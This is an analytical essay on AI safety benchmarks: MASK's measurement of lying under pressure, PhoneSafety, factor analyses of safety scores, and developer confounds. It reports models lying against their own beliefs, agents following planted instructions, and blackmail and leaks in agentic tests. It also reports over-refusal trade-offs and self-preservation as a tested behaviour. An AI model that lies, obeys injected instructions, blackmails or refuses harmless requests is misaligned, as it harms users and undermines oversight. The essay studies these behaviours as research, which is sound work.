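Models that know more tend to score higher on truthfulness tests such as TruthfulQA. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so testing for lying means comparing a model's answer with what the model itself believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on 1,500 examples. The paper shares some authors with *Safetywashing*.

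Each example concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

1. The model receives a pressure prompt, a realistic situation in which a false statement would be useful, such as drafting a press statement for someone with something to hide.
2. Separately, it answers the factual question three times under neutral conditions. For yes-or-no facts it also answers two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as its belief.
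3. Another language model extracts the position taken in each reply, and a program compares them.

A reply that contradicts the model's belief is a lie. A reply that takes no clear position counts as evasive, not as a lie. If the model answers neutral prompts inconsistently, it has no belief to contradict, so its reply doesn't count as a lie either. The benchmark also compares the belief with the truth to score accuracy. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 4%, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest.

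The automated results matched human labels 86.4% of the time on a set of 150 examples. When a follow-up question removed the pressure on GPT-4o and asked whether it had lied, its answers matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time.

Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but to lie more often. Training compute correlated at 0.873 with accuracy and at −0.599 with the honesty score, which is the share of examples without a lie. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%.

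The honesty score doesn't fully exclude inability, because a model without consistent beliefs can't lie by this definition, and the smallest models often have none. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters has the best honesty score, having lied in only 13.1% of examples. But it stated its belief under pressure in only 13.9%, and in the remaining 73% it evaded or had no belief. The published results for 32 models can also be scored in other ways.

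| What counts | Llama 3.2 1B | Grok 2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not lying | 86.9% | 37.0% | 73.4% | −0.55 |
| Stating its belief | 13.9% | 14.2% | 47.6% | 0.10 |
| Stating its belief, as a share of the cases where it did so or lied | 51% | 18% | 64% | −0.49 |

Counting only plainly honest answers removes the link to accuracy, but it also lowers a model's score for having no belief. Dropping the evasive and belief-free cases leaves a clear negative correlation, so inability doesn't fully explain the link. The MASK paper reports a check that drops only the belief-free cases, and the correlation with compute was weaker but still negative. In the same check, there was no correlation under a stricter measure that counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten runs.

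Even the results in the last row of the table may partly reflect inability. The two smallest models both stated their belief in 51% of the cases where they committed to an answer. On a yes-or-no question, replies unrelated to a model's belief would match it about half the time. Some of the apparent honesty of weak models could therefore be a failure to understand what the pressure prompt was pushing them towards.

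MASK supports the conclusion that honesty under pressure doesn't improve with capability the way TruthfulQA scores do. It is weaker evidence that scale makes models dishonest, because it only covers models from early 2025 or before, and Grok 2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ widely in honesty despite fairly similar accuracy (72.5% and 82.2%).

### Agents that are harmless because they can't act

An agent that can't find the payment button will never make an unauthorized payment, so benchmarks that count only completed harm can score incapable agents as safe. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PhoneSafety, a benchmark designed to distinguish safe behaviour from inability. It consists of 700 moments from real use of more than 130 Chinese Android apps, each chosen because the next tap matters for safety.

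In one test case, a user has asked the agent to download a song, and the screen shows a paid subscription page. Asking the user before paying is safe, and tapping the subscribe button is unsafe. An agent that scrolls, leaves the page or taps somewhere irrelevant has done nothing useful. Tang and colleagues defined the safe and unsafe actions for each moment in advance, then matched each agent's next action to one of them or to neither. Two people independently labelled a sample of 158 outputs and agreed on 86.1% of them.

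The table covers the 684 moments that could be scored automatically. The general score comes from 7,168 steps of ordinary phone use, and "harmless" includes both safe actions and doing nothing useful.

| Agent | General score | Harmless | Safe action | Nothing useful | Safe, when it acted relevantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 89.6% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7% | 85.8% | 59.2% | 26.6% | 80.7% |
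| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 92.1% | 57.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 65.2% | 15.9% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7% | 75.4% | 37.3% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7% | 71.5% | 17.4% | 54.1% | 37.9% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9% | 58.5% | 10.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 90.5% | 19.0% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

Judged by harmlessness, AutoGLM 9B is slightly safer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it took the safe action less than a third as often.

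To check that "nothing useful" reflects inability, Tang and colleagues took the screenshots away from five strong models on about 200 of the moments. Unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, which made the agents look safer, but safe actions also fell, from about 52% to 19%, and the agents did nothing useful in 77.0% of cases, up from 35.3%. If two benchmarks counted only harm, weak agents would score well on both, and a researcher could mistake their incompetence for a synergy.

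The "nothing useful" category measures more than inability. When Tang and colleagues changed the prompt to let agents act with less explicit permission, the category's share rose from 30.0% to 46.5% for Gemini. The category also includes some sensible actions that don't match the reference action. In 98 cases, 31 of them AutoGLM's, the agent asked the user for guidance when the reference action was a particular tap.

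Across the eight agents, the general score correlated at 0.906 with how often an agent took a relevant action, safe or unsafe, but at only 0.239 with how often those actions were safe. Tang and colleagues conclude that general ability doesn't reliably predict safe choices.

With eight agents, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.239 runs from about −0.56 to 0.81. The correlation also depends heavily on AutoGLM, which has by far the lowest general score but a fairly high conditional score. Among the other seven agents, the correlation is 0.71. The data are therefore compatible with a strong link between ability and safe choice among agents that can use a phone reasonably well.

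AutoGLM's conditional score is also hard to compare with the others because it is based on 195 moments, against 495 for Gemini, and the kinds of moment differ. AutoGLM took no relevant action on the 77 deceptive screens, such as popups with a fake close button, while Gemini took one on 70% of them. About 80 of AutoGLM's 130 safe actions came from cases that called for the user's confirmation, where it took no unsafe actions.

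The mix of cases can change a conditional score substantially. Tang and colleagues also scored the agents on 102 moments where the safe and unsafe actions were taps on clearly separate parts of the screen. This subset largely leaves out harmful instructions, which MobileAgent 3.5 usually carried out. Its conditional score rose from 31.4% to 80.0%, and GELab-Zero's rose from 20.2% to 65.0%. AutoGLM didn't act relevantly on any of the 102 moments, so it has no conditional score on this subset. Scoring agents only on moments where all of them acted would make the scores comparable, but it would limit the comparison to moments where the weakest agent acted, leaving out the harder ones.

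## Factor analyses and the search for a general safety factor

Eight safety benchmarks give 28 pairs of scores, and a researcher who examines them one at a time can miss a pattern common to all of them. Factor analysis is a way to explain all the correlations at once using a few hidden traits, called factors. Psychologists have used it to argue that people have a general mental ability, often called g, because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers could use it on safety scores to test whether models have a general safety trait, separate from capability, that raises all their safety scores, which is a stronger claim than a synergy between two properties.

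### From many scores to a few factors

With one factor F, a factor model describes model i's standardized score on test j as

scoreᵢⱼ = λⱼ Fᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here λⱼ is the test's loading, or how strongly the test depends on the factor F, and eᵢⱼ is the part of the score specific to that test, including noise. If the specific parts are unrelated, tests j and k correlate at λⱼ × λₖ. This is the product rule for two scores linked only through capability, except that the analyst estimates F from the scores instead of measuring it separately.

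Suppose four tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on a single factor. The last two should correlate at 0.42, the product of their loadings. If they actually correlate at 0.70, they share something that the factor doesn't capture, and the analyst may add a second factor for it.

Extra factors always improve the fit, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop adding them. The following three rules often give different numbers of factors. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures how far the model's correlations are from the observed ones, and values below 0.06 conventionally count as a close fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the improvement over a model in which all the tests are unrelated, and should exceed 0.95. Parallel analysis creates many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real one, and keeps a factor only if it accounts for more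 variance than the factor of the same rank does in 95% of them.

The analyst also decides whether factors may correlate with each other, then names each factor based on which tests load on it. These names are interpretations, since nothing in the calculation identifies a factor as "truthfulness".

Item response theory does something similar for the questions within one test. In its common two-parameter form,

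probability of a safe answer = expit(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates abler models from less able ones. Take a question with b = 0 and two models with abilities of 0.5 and −0.5. If a = 2, they answer safely 73% and 27% of the time. If a = 0.5, the figures are 56% and 44%, so the question reveals little about which model is better. Estimating θ this way gives more weight to informative questions than a plain percentage does.

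### What a safety factor would have to look like

Capability alone can produce a strong first factor in a table of safety scores, so the search for a separate safety trait needs two factors:

scoreᵢⱼ = cⱼ Gᵢ + sⱼ Sᵢ + eᵢⱼ

G is capability, S is the possible safety trait, and cⱼ and sⱼ are test j's loadings on them. If S exists, the safety benchmarks should still share one factor, with loadings of the same sign, after controlling for G.

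Raw correlations can overstate or understate how closely safety properties are related. In an invented example, truthfulness, robustness and refusal have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and −0.3 on capability, and all three have loadings of 0.4 on a real safety trait.

| Pair | Raw correlation | Correlation after removing capability |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and robustness | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Truthfulness and refusal | −0.08 | 0.28 |
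| Robustness and refusal | −0.05 | 0.23 |

An analyst who factored the raw scores would group truthfulness with robustness, leave refusal on its own, and miss the trait common to all three. Even if the safety loadings were zero, truthfulness and robustness would correlate at 0.56, and the analyst might mistake capability for safety.

Researchers have studied G much more than S, and their results depend on the models and tests they use. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) across 29 models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found one general factor accounting for 65.6% of the variance across 591 models, but only after its hypothesized structure produced impossible negative variances. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive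 Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models.

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) included one benchmark that counts as a safety test, TruthfulQA. It loaded on the same general factor as ordinary capability benchmarks, which agrees with its high correlation with capability in Ren and colleagues' data. The factor did not explain a negative correlation between TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Finding a safety factor would require several safety benchmarks.

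### Eight safety benchmarks and three factors

The largest analysis of safety benchmarks has the opposite gap. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 chat models to 5,255 prompts in eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid score for every retained prompt.

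Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose a three-factor solution, which explained 77% of the variance and had a CFI of 0.97. A single factor explained 47% and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88.

| Factor | Benchmark | What it tests | How answers are scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model as judge |
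| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model fine-tuned as judge |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model as judge |
| Refusal strictness (reversed) | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Giving truthful answers | Automatic measure of text similarity |
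| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Harm that depends on context | String matching |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so they are nearly the same test. Both correlate at between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, on which models score higher for answering harmless requests. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more harmless ones too. Averaging the three benchmarks into a "safety score" would partly cancel out this shared tendency to refuse. If refusal tests dominated the average, a developer could raise it by making its model refuse more requests of every kind.

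Refusal strictness has a correlation of 0.01 with truthfulness and 0.65 with contextual harm, and the second is high enough to question whether those two factors are separate. The evidence for exactly three factors is also mixed. One version of parallel analysis supports three and another supports two, and RMSEA never indicates a close fit. Eight benchmarks give only 28 correlations, and a three-factor model has 21 adjustable parameters to fit them. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted models directly to the individual prompts, two dimensions had the best BIC, a criterion that penalizes complexity, but predictions for held-out models improved a great deal up to three dimensions and only slightly at four. They treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

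The three factors in the table also exactly match three scoring methods. Language models judged all the benchmarks in the refusal group, string matching scored both contextual harm benchmarks, and other automatic scorers scored the remaining two. This may be chance, and the refusal factor makes sense given its content. The other two factors are harder to interpret. Do-Not-Answer is a refusal benchmark, but it groups with TruthfulQA instead of the other refusal benchmarks. The truthfulness and contextual harm factors also each depend mainly on a single correlation between two benchmarks, 0.52 for truthfulness and 0.58 for contextual harm.

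Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not relate any of the factors to capability, and none of their eight benchmarks is a general capability test. Their study shows that safety benchmarks don't measure one trait, but it can't show whether a common trait remains after controlling for capability. Even the correlation of 0.01 between truthfulness and strictness is compatible with either a trade-off or a possible synergy. If truthfulness correlates with capability at 0.6 and strictness does at 0.4, their partial correlation is −0.31, a trade-off. If strictness instead correlates with capability at −0.4, the partial correlation is +0.34, a possible synergy.

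Adjusting for capability is much less likely to change the negative correlation between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. For capability alone to produce a correlation of −0.7, it would have to correlate at about 0.84 with one property and −0.84 with the other. In Ren and colleagues' tests of chat models, jailbreak benchmarks correlated with capability at only about −0.3 to −0.4.

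### Benchmarks that share a label and benchmarks that share a format

Desai and colleagues had results from 53 models on 39 safety benchmarks and 17 capability benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as refusal, bias or reasoning. If the benchmarks measure those concepts, benchmarks in the same group should rank models similarly, and more similarly than benchmarks in different groups do. Before this comparison, they dropped four benchmarks because the best models barely beat the median model, and four more because the rankings depended on whether models followed the answer format.

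The capability benchmarks ranked models similarly even when their labels differed. Reasoning tests correlated about as strongly with knowledge tests as with other reasoning tests, as expected if there is a strong general factor. But among the safety benchmarks for refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative, even between benchmarks with the same label.

Desai and colleagues also used item response theory to test whether one ability could predict models' answers on two benchmarks as well as separate abilities could. Using separate abilities raised AUROC by 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label and by 0.032 for pairs of safety benchmarks with the same label. The largest gain, 0.062, was for a refusal benchmark paired with an over-refusal benchmark. This agrees with the opposite loadings in the study of eight benchmarks, which used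 a different set of models.

Some safety benchmarks appear to measure capability. Benchmarks labelled ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. The clearest case is accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias. A BBQ question might say that Maria and John often go to the gym together and ask who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

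Scores on DecodingTrust's fairness test, by contrast, correlate strongly but negatively with knowledge benchmarks. In this test, a model predicts from a list of attributes whether someone earns more than $50,000, and it scores lower if its predictions differ by sex or race. A model that knows more about real inequality may produce larger differences and score worse. Among the benchmarks examined closely, the exception was OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal. Its scores agreed far more with other over-refusal benchmarks than with any capability concept.

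How benchmarks score answers also affects how well they agree. Desai and colleagues tried to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they share a concept and whether they share a format. When they classified formats only by whether a language model did the scoring, the coefficient was 0.526 for sharing a format and −0.058 for sharing a concept. With a finer classification of formats, both predicted the correlation, but the coefficient for format was twice as large (0.275 against 0.138).

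These coefficients probably exaggerate the effect of format. The comparison covers reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, and language models mostly judge the refusal ones, so part of the apparent format effect is a difference between refusal and ability. A better clue is that one refusal benchmark with multiple-choice answers grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the refusal benchmarks that language models judge. This suggests that benchmarks for the same concept can fall into different groups when their formats differ, which makes the match between factors and scoring methods in the study of eight benchmarks more worrying.

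Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove general ability before comparing concepts. They suggest that future work subtract the first principal component of the correlations among all the benchmarks. This is risky because most of their benchmarks are safety tests. If a general safety trait existed, it could make up part of that component, and the subtraction would remove it too. A capability score made only from the capability benchmarks would avoid this.

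### Safety, privacy and refusal across nine services

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models, combined the results into nine scores they call services, and correlated these scores with each other.

| Pair of services | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to altered text and robustness to unusual styles | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.83 |
| Avoiding invented facts and writing secure code | 0.73 | 0.62 to 0.81 |
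| Privacy and safety alignment | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| Safety alignment and answering harmless requests | −0.22 | −0.40 to −0.02 |
| Jailbreak resistance and answering harmless requests | −0.39 | −0.54 to −0.20 |

The strong positive correlations, which look like synergies, are the ones that capability is most likely to explain. The service for altered text uses AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, and the one for invented facts includes TruthfulQA and two sets of general-knowledge questions. Capability also varies widely across the panel. In the Qwen 3.5 family, the average score over the nine services rises from 59.0 for the model with 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 for the one with 4 billion, but only about three points more for the one with 27 billion. The smallest models could therefore account for much of the correlation. Deniz and colleagues attribute these clusters to improvements in core capabilities.

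They call the negative correlations a "safety tax", because models that resist jailbreaks tend to refuse more harmless requests. The effect is real but moderate. The correlation of −0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variance and is much weaker than the correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 between the refusal benchmarks and OR-Bench-Hard. It is probably weaker because resisting jailbreaks differs from refusing plain harmful requests.

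Privacy's correlations with the other eight services averaged only 0.13 in absolute value, and Deniz and colleagues conclude that it is nearly independent of them. But the privacy score averages tests that may respond to capability in opposite ways. Some check whether the model reproduces memorized email addresses or names, and a model that remembers more could do worse on these. Others check whether it recognizes a sensitive request or agrees with people's judgements about privacy, and a more capable model could do better on these. If so, the two effects could cancel in the average and make privacy look unrelated to the other services. Desai and colleagues, using other tests, found that privacy scores fell strongly as capability rose.

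The 121 models also provide less evidence than 121 independent models would. Four Qwen 3.5 models in the top 20, with 9 to 122 billion parameters, score 98.7 to 99.5 on jailbreaks and 48.4 to 54.1 on privacy. Their profiles are nearly identical, so the intervals in the table are too narrow.

### Agents that rank differently on every test

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* compared the model rankings from AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which measures whether an agent breaks rules to reach a target. It quantified the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if they are all identical and 0 if every model has the same average rank. For four unrelated rankings, W averages 0.25. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10.

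A low W is evidence against a trait that improves all four scores, but it doesn't rule out a common factor that loads positively on some scores and negatively on others. There are signs of one in the published scores. Across the 11 models, unsafe behaviour on AgentHarm correlates with unsafe behaviour on ODCV-Bench at about 0.30, while unsafe behaviour on AgentDojo correlates at about −0.32 with AgentHarm and −0.63 with ODCV-Bench. Grok 4.20 is the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo.

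The AgentDojo results need checking before anyone relies on them. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the planted instructions in 100% of AgentDojo cases and in none of the InjecAgent cases, although both benchmarks test resistance to planted instructions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* treats the 100% as a genuine weakness of highly capable agents and notes that most parts of AgentDojo rank the models alike. Those parts would agree just as well if the scale had been reversed by mistake, and correcting that mistake would turn both negative correlations positive. InjecAgent barely affects W, because ten of the 11 models scored zero and the other failed one case in 50. The audit therefore shows that a developer can't rely on one agent-safety benchmark to predict another, but it provides little evidence about how many underlying traits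 the benchmarks measure.

### A claimed general factor of alignment

One study does report a general factor. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 realistic conversations designed to tempt them into misbehaving. The conversations cover 37 behaviours in six categories, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of human control. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from 1 to 5. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, and Petrova and Burden compare the resulting factor to g. The exception was self-preservation, where models that scored higher tended to score lower on the general factor.

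They regard alignment as distinct from capability, partly because the MASK benchmark found that honesty doesn't rise with capability. That is a reason to expect a separate factor for honesty under pressure, but it doesn't establish one for the other behaviours. The order of the models suggests that capability is one of several influences on their scores. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 come first and are also among the most capable models on the list. But capability can't explain why Mistral Large 3 comes last, at 2.92, behind the much smaller Mistral Small 3.2, at 3.05.

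Using a single judge could also produce a common factor. If a model's general manner influenced Claude Opus 4.5's grades, it could raise them on every behaviour. Petrova and Burden compared the judge's grades with human ratings on 50 conversations and found a correlation of 0.84. However, the judge and the people rarely agreed on which faults a conversation contained (an F1 of 0.11). The grades are therefore good enough to rank models, but less reliable for telling 37 behaviours apart.

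The panel of 24 models is also small for this method, which relies on 666 correlations between 37 behaviours. With so few models, the 95% interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −0.40 to 0.40. The general factor may be real, but its size and the exceptions to it are uncertain.

The result doesn't necessarily contradict the study of eight benchmarks. Petrova and Burden's rubric gives its top grade to responses that are "appropriate and helpful", so needless refusals can lower the same score. Some of the eight benchmarks reward refusing, while others reward answering. A general factor is easier to find when every test rewards the same balance between the two.

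### The analysis that would settle the question

A convincing test would run many capability and safety benchmarks on the same models and fit a bifactor model, in which every benchmark loads on a general factor and a narrower one. The capability benchmarks alone should define the general factor. The researcher would then check whether a single safety factor explains the remaining correlations better than several separate factors do.

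Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, fit factor models to six capability benchmarks, using results from more than 4,000 AI models on a public leaderboard. A bifactor model predicted held-out answers with an AUROC of 0.95. A more flexible version, which let the narrow factors correlate, matched the observed correlations slightly better but predicted held-out answers much worse, with an AUROC of 0.77. Some flexible models still fit well when Hardy and colleagues assigned the questions to benchmarks at random. A good fit alone is therefore weak evidence for a safety factor, and studies should also report how well their models predict held-out answers and how well they fit after the same random assignment.

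They then examined which features of the models predicted each factor. The general factor rose reliably with the number of parameters. The factor specific to instruction following was almost unrelated to size but strongly related to post-training. Some training choices associated with better instruction following were also associated with worse "soft reasoning" (solving puzzles set in stories). Similar results for safety would be valuable because they would show which traits change together under the same kind of training, once the general factor is accounted for.

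A simpler method is to subtract a capability score from each safety score and factor the residuals. As with partial correlation, a noisy capability score removes only part of the effect of capability, and the remainder then forms its own factor. This factor's loadings would be proportional to the benchmarks' correlations with capability, so researchers could recognize it by a strong positive loading on TruthfulQA and a strong negative loading on WMDP, where not knowing dangerous facts counts as safe. A true safety factor should load positively on both.

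If language models judge all the safety benchmarks and the capability benchmarks are all multiple-choice, the "safety factor" may only be a trait that the judges favor. Each property needs at least two tests with different scoring methods, so that the factor model can include separate factors for the methods. Few safety properties currently have two such tests.

The hardest requirement to meet is having enough models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* cites a minimum of more than 100 for factor analysis, and even published analyses of capability fall short. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), for example, bases its main components on 19 models. Large panels have a different problem, which is that most of their models are related. Many of the entries that Hardy and colleagues used are fine-tuned, merged or compressed copies of a few originals, and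 they had to model the differences between contributors explicitly. In the study of eight safety benchmarks, 36 of the 192 models are Qwen models.

None of these studies combines all the necessary parts. The quickest first step would be to add capability scores for the 134 models with complete results on the eight safety benchmarks, or to fit a bifactor model to the scores that Desai and colleagues have released. Their sample of 53 models would be large enough to detect only a strong factor, since the interval around a correlation of zero would run from about −0.27 to 0.27.

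A clear safety factor wouldn't establish a synergy, since it could come from companies that train their models for several safety properties at once.

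## Developers and shared training recipes as confounders

A company that wants a trustworthy chatbot usually works on several safety properties together. It pays people to write examples of good refusals, trains the model to admit doubt, and hires red-teamers to try to make the model misbehave. Its models then do well on refusal, honesty and jailbreak tests, while models from a company that skips this work do badly on all three. The scores are therefore correlated across companies even if no part of the work helps any other part. Adjusting for capability doesn't remove the correlation, because equally capable models can come from companies with different priorities.

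The developer can confound the relationship between refusal and honesty, as age did for foot size and reading. In an invented example, six equally capable models come from two developers. The careful developer's three models refuse 88%, 90% and 92% of harmful requests and answer honestly 79%, 82% and 79% of the time. The careless developer's three models have refusal rates of 58%, 60% and 62% and honesty rates of 49%, 52% and 49%. Refusal and honesty correlate at 0.99 across all six models, but at zero within each developer's models.

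### How one recipe reaches several scores

Developers shape much of a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people judge answers under the developer's guidelines and one reward model can serve several chat models. If the guidelines favour cautious and candid answers, every model trained this way becomes more cautious and more candid. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with nearly identical reasoning scores could react in opposite ways to a user's mistaken premise, and it attributes the difference to developers' design choices. The paper infers this from finished models, but capability can't explain a difference between models that reason equally well.

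Different companies also use similar training recipes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The errors of each pair of models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, which the paper suggests may be due to overlapping training data and similar human-feedback training. These figures overstate the similarity, because a model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If half the questions resolved "yes", forecasts that were independent of each other and of the outcome, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, would give errors that correlate at 0.8.

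Better evidence comes from questions with several wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. On a leaderboard of 349 open models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Sharing a company raised agreement on that leaderboard by about 7 points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models agreed more even when they came from different companies. In the group of 71, two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13 points more than two average models, while sharing a company added only 2 points. These are errors of knowledge, and safety behaviour may differ more between companies.

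In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. The new model can pick up any behavior in those outputs, including how the teacher refuses and hedges, so several safety scores may change at once. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families with 56 jailbreak techniques and concluded that distillation and other post-training may systematically weaken safety. Deniz and colleagues compared the internal representations of base models and their distilled versions on 50 altered sentences from AdvGLUE. Distillation from DeepSeek's R1 produced representations almost unrelated to the base model's, while another method, IDA, kept them close. Researchers therefore can't predict which models a distilled model will behave like from its base model alone.

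Many open models start from the same base. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models that share the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama and descend from only six models trained from scratch. Shared ancestry isn't always obvious from the weights. CodeLlama differs more from Llama 2, its ancestor, than some independently trained models do, so the paper introduces statistical tests to find related pairs.

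Outsiders can't examine the weights of closed models. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and knew of no public statement linking the two models. A researcher who sorted models by company name would count this pair as independent.

A few related models can also create apparent structure in a whole table of results. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what overall skill explained. After removing an effect of answer-letter preferences, Ali found only a marginal excess and tied it to two pairs of near-duplicate models and one outlier, Llama 3.2 1B.

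### Filters around the model

Some developers also screen requests before the model receives them. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) sent 14 models 2,680 harmful prompts in four languages, covering 335 risk categories. A language model graded each reply as a refusal (1), a partial or evasive answer (0.5) or full compliance (0). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both averaged 1.00 because moderation on their developers' services blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The other 12 models ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

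The two perfect scores describe the service customers use, but they don't show how the models themselves would have answered. Such a filter can also raise scores on every benchmark made of harmful requests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also scored 1.00 on the original AIR-BENCH prompts from 2024.

Hate speech and advice in heavily regulated industries are two of the benchmark's risk categories. In the published scores, safety in these two categories has a rank correlation of 0.16 among the 12 models judged on their own behaviour, and 0.46 when the two filtered models are added. Those two are also among the most capable of the 14, so their filters would make safety seem to rise with capability as well. *AIR-BENCH Live* did not measure how many harmless requests the filters block, so the comparison is incomplete.

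### Differences within and between developers

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that developers matter after adjusting for capability. They expanded their panel to 41 models from 12 developers and scored each model on avoiding blackmail and leaks and on safety under jailbreaks. Six developers had at least four models each, enough to calculate a rank correlation between capability and safety within each developer.

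| Developer | Models | Capability and safety under jailbreaks | Capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.67 | +0.71 |
| Google | 4 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.64 | +0.59 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5 | +0.80 | −0.90 |
| Weighted average | 30 | +0.26 | −0.14 |

The table includes too few models per developer to show that safety work keeps pace with capability at two companies but not at several others. Even if capability and safety were unrelated, the two rankings of four models would match exactly or be exactly reversed one time in twelve. If there were no relation within any developer, the weighted average would fall between about −0.40 and 0.40 in 95% of such panels, so neither average is distinguishable from zero. The Anthropic models also score near the maximum for safety, which leaves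 little variation for capability to explain.

Capability does not explain all of the safety differences between developers. Wang and colleagues adjusted the safety ranks for capability and compared the seven developers that had at least three models. Developer accounted for 51% of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and for 67% in safety under jailbreaks. Randomly dividing the same 33 models into seven groups would on average account for about 19%. Correcting for this gives effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.57. Removing one developer at a time gives 0.27 to 0.39 for the first outcome and 0.41 to 0.69 for the second, so no single company accounts for the result. Among three models of similar capability, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

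Wang and colleagues note that their capability score covers only knowledge and reasoning, so a difference in agent skills could be mistaken for a difference between developers. They present the effect sizes as descriptions of these particular models, without significance tests or causal claims. Grader bias is a smaller concern. Kim and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge tends to overrate weaker models, especially those from its own developer. A GPT-4o grader scored both of these outcomes, but graders from other developers ranked the models almost identically (correlations of 0.97 and 0.98).

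An earlier comparison, *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google consistently ranked highest, but with ten evaluations per model, no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Developers can therefore produce a sizeable correlation between two safety scores on their own. If p and q are the shares of variation in the two scores that lie between developers, then

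correlation = √(pq) × (correlation between developers' averages) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) × (correlation within developers)

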